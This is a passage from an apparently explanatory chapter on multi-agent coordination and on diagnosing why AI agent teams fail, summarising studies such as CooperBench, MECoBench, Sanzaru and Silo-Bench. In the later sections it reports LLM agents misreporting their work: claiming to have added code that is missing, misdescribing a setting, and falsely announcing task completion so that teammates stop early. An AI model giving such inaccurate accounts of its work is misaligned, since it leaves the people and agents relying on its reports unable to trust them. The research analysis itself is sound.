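If both agents change their codes at once, they still disagree. Either one has to keep its code while the other adapts, or each has to choose at random whether to change until only one does.

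### Randomising the channel

Agents will learn to work out a code during play if training prevents them from memorising one. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) tested this with a teacher and a student. Both see three items, one at a time, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the items again, and it sends a symbol so that the student can identify that item.

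They randomised the channel in two ways. *Channel permutation* shuffles the symbols at the start of each episode and keeps that mapping until the end. *Message mutation* replaces individual symbols at random, so the teacher also has to keep track of what the student received. The randomness applied only during training:

| Training | Student correct with a stranger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary channel | 39% |
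| Channel permutation | 96% |
| Message mutation, 30% of symbols | 98% |
| Message mutation, every symbol | 49% |

Agents with the ordinary channel were always right with the partners they had trained with, but their accuracy with separately trained partners was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Mutating every symbol helped little because the teacher never learned to choose distinct symbols on its own.

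Cope and Schoots note that permuting all the symbols is a form of Other-Play. It works here because the student can learn the code before having to use it, which isn't possible in the one-round two-target game. Permutation took longer to train, and its teachers never learned to adapt. Mutation produced teachers that did adapt, but it needed extra losses that rewarded agents for following the code set up in the episode.

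Both agents saw the items during the lesson, but the sender's private goal is hidden from its teammate when the message arrives. The teammate can learn what the message meant only later, from the sender's behaviour or the team's result. For example, a warehouse robot could send a symbol and then drive to shelf 12 in full view of the others.

### Policies written as code

In Gessler and colleagues' "test-time" kitchens, agents must form a convention during play. They have no button to display the recipe, but they find out whether each delivery was correct. None of the methods the researchers tested scored more than 23 in cross-play on these layouts.

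In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues raised these scores considerably without a new training algorithm. They gave a language model a description of the game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The instructions asked for a program that would do well with independently written partners, but the model could test it only in self-play, including with partners it had written itself. The finished program runs without the language model. Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions with differently worded instructions.

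The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores:

| Method | Grounded, simple | Test-time, simple | Test-time, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 95 / 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 | 214 / 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 | 231 / 218 |

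On the grounded layout, the programs scored lower in self-play than ordinary agents did, probably in part because each button press deducts 5 points, while a correct dish earns 20. Programs written by different models also worked well together, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 54 in self-play and 8 in cross-play on the simple test-time layout. But when Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

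### A sender with a belief about its receiver

One of GPT-6 Astra's programs for the simple test-time layout reverses the usual roles, because its sender keeps a belief about how the receiver reads messages. The sender signals by arranging markers on counters. It considers many possible "decoders", each of which assigns a recipe, or no meaning, to every arrangement. It then does the following:

1. When the cook starts a dish, the sender raises the probability of decoders that predicted that ingredient.
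2. If the pot stays empty for more than 35 steps while the message is unchanged, it raises the probability of decoders that give the message no meaning.
3. It scores each arrangement by its likely effect, with 1 for the right recipe, −0.25 for no response and −1 for the wrong recipe, and subtracts a small cost for each marker.
4. It normally sends the arrangement with the highest score, but avoids changing its message while the cook is filling the pot.

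For example, suppose the sender assigns a probability of 0.4 to the cook reading an arrangement correctly, 0.4 to the cook reading it as the wrong recipe, and 0.2 to the cook not recognising it. Ignoring the penalty for markers, the score is 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05. If the cook does nothing, the program multiplies these probabilities by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98 and rescales them to sum to 1. The probability that the cook doesn't recognise the arrangement rises to 0.92, and the score falls to −0.23. An untried arrangement that still scores −0.05 is now better, so the sender changes its message.

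The program's cook adapts as well. If the message changes while food is in the pot and the new message persists, the cook treats the change as a correction and revises its interpretation. In a program by Claude Fable 5.1 for the wide layout, only the cook adapts. The sender always signals in the same way, and the cook weighs 17 explanations of what the signals mean. Chirra and colleagues don't report how these programs would score without their beliefs, so the examples don't show how much each mechanism contributes.

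The models may also coordinate well because they learned from similar text. Programs written by the same model could share default choices that a stranger's program would lack. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the kitchen layouts. GPT-6 Astra could name none of the six layouts and both Claude models named all six, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. On two new layouts, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 64 and 75 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, though shared default choices still might.

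### Where code falls short

In Hanabi, the programs did worse than the strongest trained networks in both self-play and cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long history of play, while recurrent networks can learn to do this from billions of steps.

They also tested the programs with two kinds of outside partner. One kind had learned from records of human games. The other, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows the "H-group" conventions that many human players use. In some tests, the language model received a written description of these conventions.

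| Policy | Own partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO with extra exploration | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, using GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

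The first row shows that near-perfect cross-play between runs of one method does not guarantee success with outsiders. The written conventions helped greatly with the bot that follows them but not with the bots trained on human games. If the designers of a team can talk beforehand, publishing the conventions is therefore a simple remedy, provided the partners use them.

The hybrid in the last row is a recurrent network trained by self-play with an added loss:

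L = L_SP − λ E[log π(a_code | τ)]

Here a_code is the action the written program would choose, and λ is 0.2. The added term steers the network towards the program's conventions, while self-play improves how well it uses them. The hybrid recovered almost all of the lost score and did best with both kinds of outside partner.

### Human partners

Bots trained on human games are only a substitute for people. Hu and colleagues tested their Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without being told how either worked. The researchers varied the order of the two games and used the same decks for both agents.

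Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games for teams with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, although the study was small.

The self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so that score was a poor guide to how it would do with people. Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs with people, and warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans.

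## Finding out why a communicating team failed

A low reward shows that a team failed, but not where. The experimenter can narrow down the cause by recording what happened at six stages and comparing each with the one before.

Suppose robot 1 has an order for shelf 12, robot 2 should keep that aisle clear, and the order arrives late. The log could show any of these faults:

| Stage | What to compare | Example of a fault |
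|---|---|---|
| Formed | The sender's goal and its plan | Robot 1 plans a route to shelf 21 |
| Sent | The plan and the outgoing message | The plan is right, but the message leaves out the shelf |
| Received | The outgoing and incoming messages | The message arrives after robot 2 has entered the aisle |
| Decoded | The incoming message and the receiver's belief | Robot 2 gets "12" but believes that the goal is 21 |
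| Acted on | The receiver's belief and its action | Robot 2 has the right belief and enters the aisle anyway |
| Kept to | The message and the sender's later actions | Robot 1 announces shelf 12, then goes to recharge |

Some of these entries are hard to record. A reinforcement-learning agent may have no explicit plan, so the experimenter has to run its policy forward from the recorded state to see where the agent goes. If the receiver doesn't output its beliefs, the experimenter needs a probe to estimate them. Language models often write down their plans and interpretations but may act against them, like the model that reported a wall and then walked into it.

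The order matters because an early fault usually causes later ones. If the message never arrives, robot 2's belief will probably be wrong too, and retraining its decoder would not help. But the first fault in the log may not have caused the failure, since teams recover from some mistakes. To check, the experimenter can correct one stage, rerun the episode and see whether the team succeeds. This is like the message replacements used to test listening, except that the new content is correct.

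A team can also fail often even if no stage is weak. If each stage works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six work only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time.

### Searching for rare failures in trained policies

A well-trained team rarely fails, so random episodes provide few failures to diagnose. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, November 2026) introduced DisQ, a method that searches for starting positions where the agents' predictions of how well the episode will go differ. Agents with a shared reward should predict similar returns, so a large difference may be a warning of failure.

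DisQ needs agents that each estimate action values Qᵢ from their own observations oᵢ. For a starting state s, it takes each agent's highest value and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |maxₐ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, a)|, summed over all pairs i < j

If one agent expects a return of 100 and the other expects 20, D is 80. The researchers measured D at the start of 25 ordinary episodes and set a threshold that about 10% of starts exceed. They then ran only the starts above it. Calculating D requires no simulation, so rejecting a start takes almost no computation.

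They tested trained teams on four types of task, with 25,000 random episodes for each team. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was more than two standard deviations below that team's own average. Between 0% and 4.7% of episodes failed when the agents shared one network, and between 0% and 5.6% when each had its own. Teams that collected coins were the most robust, failing in at most 0.04% of episodes. The least robust teams played Speaker Listener, where one agent has to tell another which landmark to go to.

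To compare search methods, Gross and colleagues redefined failure as a reward within the lowest 5% from random testing. The table shows the percentage of executed episodes that failed in Speaker Listener. Genetic search repeatedly alters the starting positions that gave the lowest rewards:

| Search method | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Random starts chosen by DisQ | 10.9% | 11.4% |
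| Genetic search | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 18.2% | 22.7% |

With separate networks, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. Random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250.

When three agents with a shared network had to cover three landmarks, using DisQ to choose random starts lowered the failure rate to 3.4%. DisQ made no useful difference in a game about fighting zombies, where the starting positions had little effect on the reward.

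Many failures begin without disagreement. In the two-agent version of the landmark task with separate networks, 22% of failures had a large D at the start, 60% developed one later, and 18% never did. The two cars at the crossroads could fail without disagreeing at the start, because each would expect a high reward if it thought the other would wait.

A low reward also doesn't prove that coordination failed, because one agent may have acted badly. Gross and colleagues therefore checked for visible errors. In Speaker Listener, the listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark in about 99% of failures, but also in about 64% of the other episodes, or 66% overall. In the standard version of the task, which has three landmarks, a listener that ignored every message would be nearest to a wrong one about 67% of the time.

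The messages therefore seem to have had little effect on where the listener ended up, even in normal episodes. A failure threshold based on the team's own average cannot detect this, because a team that never communicates successfully still scores normally against its own average. Researchers should compare the team with one that has no channel before they search for rare failures.

### Plans that do not get across

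Language-model teams state their intentions in plain words, so their logs are easier to read. Several studies from 2026 used these logs to count the causes of failure, but they reached different conclusions.

*SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) makes communication difficult on purpose. Three agents have to defuse a simulated bomb by cutting the right wires. The agent called Deaf sees the bomb but cannot hear. Mute has the manual but can send only hand symbols, which have no agreed meaning at the start. Blind can cut the wires but cannot see. Mute therefore has to sign the answer to Deaf, who then tells Blind in speech.

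Seven models each played 216 episodes as a team of three. Success ranged from 20% for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Li and colleagues assigned each of the 771 losses to one decisive cause:

| Type of cause | Share of losses | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | About 60% | The team had no shared code, left out a fact, misread a message or took too long to exchange answers |
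| Reasoning | About 25% | Mute chose the wrong wire, or the answer was out of date when Blind cut |
| Execution | 14% | An agent hesitated over a correct instruction, or acted before there was an answer |

Dividing the information made the puzzles much harder. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of them alone, with all the information, but only 41% as a team of three. Explaining the communication routes did not help, and the most detailed instructions lowered Luna's success rate from 40.7% to 20.8%, mainly because more teams ran out of time.

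Agents that share a language can still leave out the important part of a plan. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other in English. The researchers then merged the two sets of edits and tested both features.

In one failed task, the agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed on which lines each would edit, but not on the default value of a new setting. One agent's code set it to False, as the task required, while the other agent reported it as True.

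Across 652 tasks, messages reduced editing conflicts for most models but made no significant difference to success. Early plans were particularly helpful. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases with a plan in the first turn and 51.5% of cases without one. Two agents still did worse than one. A single GPT-5 agent completed both features in 315 tasks, while two completed them in 183. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 307 and 168.

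### Plans that arrive but are not used

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench conversations to find the causes. The most common, at 42%, was a failure of *expectation*, in which one agent clearly stated what it was doing and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In one case, an agent announced where it would insert a list of filters, but its partner made edits without accounting for the insertion.

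A conversation log cannot show whether an agent misunderstood its partner's message or understood it and failed to use it. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could copy the agent just before it edits the code and ask the copy what its partner is changing. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent misunderstood the message, while a right answer would suggest that it understood but chose the wrong action.

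*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in simulated homes, where agents with camera views must find and move objects. The study tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and several open-weight families. Agents often tried to grab the same object. The duplicate-grab rate was 21.9% for pairs using InternVL3.5-241B and reached 57.4% for teams of five using Qwen3-32B-VL. The action log shows when a duplicate grab happens, but the cause could lie at any earlier stage.

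Removing messages consistently lowered performance in these homes, unlike in CooperBench. One likely reason is that "I'll take the cup" is enough to keep two agents from grabbing the same cup, while a coding agent has to describe its work in enough detail for a partner who can't see it to write compatible code.

Success rates were 12 to 13 percentage points higher when agents requested a specific action, such as checking a cupboard, and 10 to 16 points lower when they asked about a teammate's position or progress. CooperBench agents also asked more questions per plan sent when their edits ended in conflict. Questions are probably more a sign of trouble than a cause, so banning them would be a poor remedy.

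In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded that agents are good at exchanging information but bad at combining it. They split the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents. One simple task was to find the largest number in the whole dataset. The average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

The agents often chose a sensible pattern of communication, such as sending all the partial results to one agent. But in the 301 runs that the researchers examined for causes, three problems were common:

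- In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough teammates.
- In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, an agent had all the data but calculated the answer incorrectly.

Only the third kind of problem is clearly a failure to combine information. Some runs had more than one problem. In one example of the first kind, an agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others when it answered 208 instead of 114. It should have known to wait, but it also lacked the data it needed.

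Liu, Yang and colleagues also point to the difference between partial and full success. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88% and a success rate of 62%. The partial score for these tasks is the proportion of agents whose answer is close enough to the correct one, while a run succeeds only if every agent is correct. This difference does not show that reasoning was at fault, because if one agent out of 100 missed the final message, the run would fail with a partial score of 99%.

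### Broken promises and uncorrected errors

Another 32% of the CooperBench failures were broken commitments, a form of message-plan mismatch. In one, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported finishing, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner had relied on the promise because it could not see the first agent's copy of the code.

An experimenter can't diagnose a broken promise from the merged code alone, because merging can also lose work. In another case, the merge reported no conflicts even though one agent's additions had disappeared. The experimenter should therefore compare the promise with the sender's own copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact code their partner will depend on, which would make the promise easier to check.

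False reports of success can do great damage even when they are rare. In MECoBench, agents wrongly announced that the whole task was complete in only 1% to 1.5% of cases, but these announcements could make the whole team stop early. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the false announcements reduced success by 73.7% when agents could work in parallel and by 40.9% when they had to pass objects to one another.

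Teams can also miss chances to correct an error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answered the same question, read one another's answers and revised their own. It found recovery or correction failures in 94.9% of the debates and problems with reaching a decision in 83.4%. The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct an error.

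Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error:

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Wrong view of the question persists after correction | 8% | 60% |

Finding a reasoning error in a failed debate is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure. The other differences may be partly due to the labelling method. The model labelled successful debates without knowing their outcome, but for failed debates it was instructed to look for the causes of a failure. For this reason, Pitre and colleagues interpret only the large differences.

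### How reliable the labels are

The studies assigned causes and checked their methods in different ways. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and F1 combines the rates of missed and false labels. A score of 1 is perfect for both.

| Study | Models tested | Who assigned the causes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench, January | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2, two Qwen3 models | People, for 50 failures | A GPT-5 judge matched people on visible symptoms in 48 of 50 cases |
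| Silo-Bench, March | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B | Rules, then two people who reviewed a sample | Kappa 0.87 between the two people |
| Sanzaru, October | Seven models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | Three Opus 5 coders, with a fourth to settle disputes | Kappa 0.83 between the three coders |
| Failed debates, October | Seven open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters | GPT models | F1 of 0.91 for broad labels and 0.84 for detailed ones, compared with people |

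The CooperBench check covers symptoms such as duplicated work, not the underlying causes. The order of those causes is also uncertain, because the sample has only 50 failures. Communication accounted for the remaining 26%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 40%, which overlaps the interval of about 29% to 56% for expectation.

In Sanzaru, the high agreement among the first three coders, all copies of Opus 5, shows that the model applied the categories consistently, but it could still have applied them wrongly. A person reviewed 157 cases that had gone to the fourth coder but none on which the first three had fully agreed, so an error that all three made would have gone unnoticed. MECoBench used keyword rules to find types of behaviour in its logs. Such rules are consistent but miss unusual wording.

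The success rates will go out of date sooner than the methods. CooperBench tested much older models than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which wrote the cooking programs described earlier. Even Sanzaru, from October, left out the most capable models because of their cost.

### Whether talking or reasoning is the bottleneck

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in their tasks. In Sanzaru, a team has to invent a code before Mute can communicate, so communication often fails first. Silo-Bench agents can send ordinary text from the start, which leaves more room for errors in deciding when to stop and how to combine the data.

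The categories also differ. An agent that answers too early counts as a reasoning problem in Silo-Bench but as an execution problem in Sanzaru. CooperBench's three causes don't include ordinary coding mistakes. But a single GPT-5 agent failed 337 of the 652 tasks, and a pair failed 469, so many of the pair's failures might have happened without any coordination problem.

Even with the same faults and categories, the way of counting can change the result. Suppose communication goes wrong in 40% of episodes and reasoning goes wrong, independently, in another random 40%. Out of 100 episodes, 24 have only a communication fault, 24 have only a reasoning fault and 16 have both, so 64 fail:

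| Way of counting | Communication | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault, as a share of failures | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Every fault, as a share of all episodes | 40% | 40% |
| Only the earliest fault in each failure | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Only the latest fault in each failure | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Pitre and colleagues used the first method and Silo-Bench used the second. Silo-Bench reports early answers in 37% of all runs, but if every label belongs to a failed run, they occurred in 76% of failures. Sanzaru's coders asked which single correction would have saved the team. When no single correction would have been enough, they chose the earliest fault that made the loss certain. This rule makes them more likely to choose communication faults, because communication usually comes before the final decision.

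The main cause of failure also changes as models improve. Communication failures caused about 75% of losses for the two weakest models in Sanzaru. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the strongest, they caused only 30%, while reasoning failures caused 60%. A team that gets its messages across reaches the later stages more often, so a larger share of its failures happens there.

Communication also takes reasoning, because an agent has to work out what its teammates can perceive and what they already know. Li and colleagues tested this indirectly by letting Qwen-3.8-Flash think without a limit before each reply. Its success rate rose from 20.4% to 59.7%, or 85 more wins over 216 episodes. Without the extra thinking, it had lost 172 episodes, only about 43 of them due to reasoning or execution. Even if thinking had prevented all of the reasoning and execution losses, about half of the extra wins would still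 have to come from fewer communication failures.
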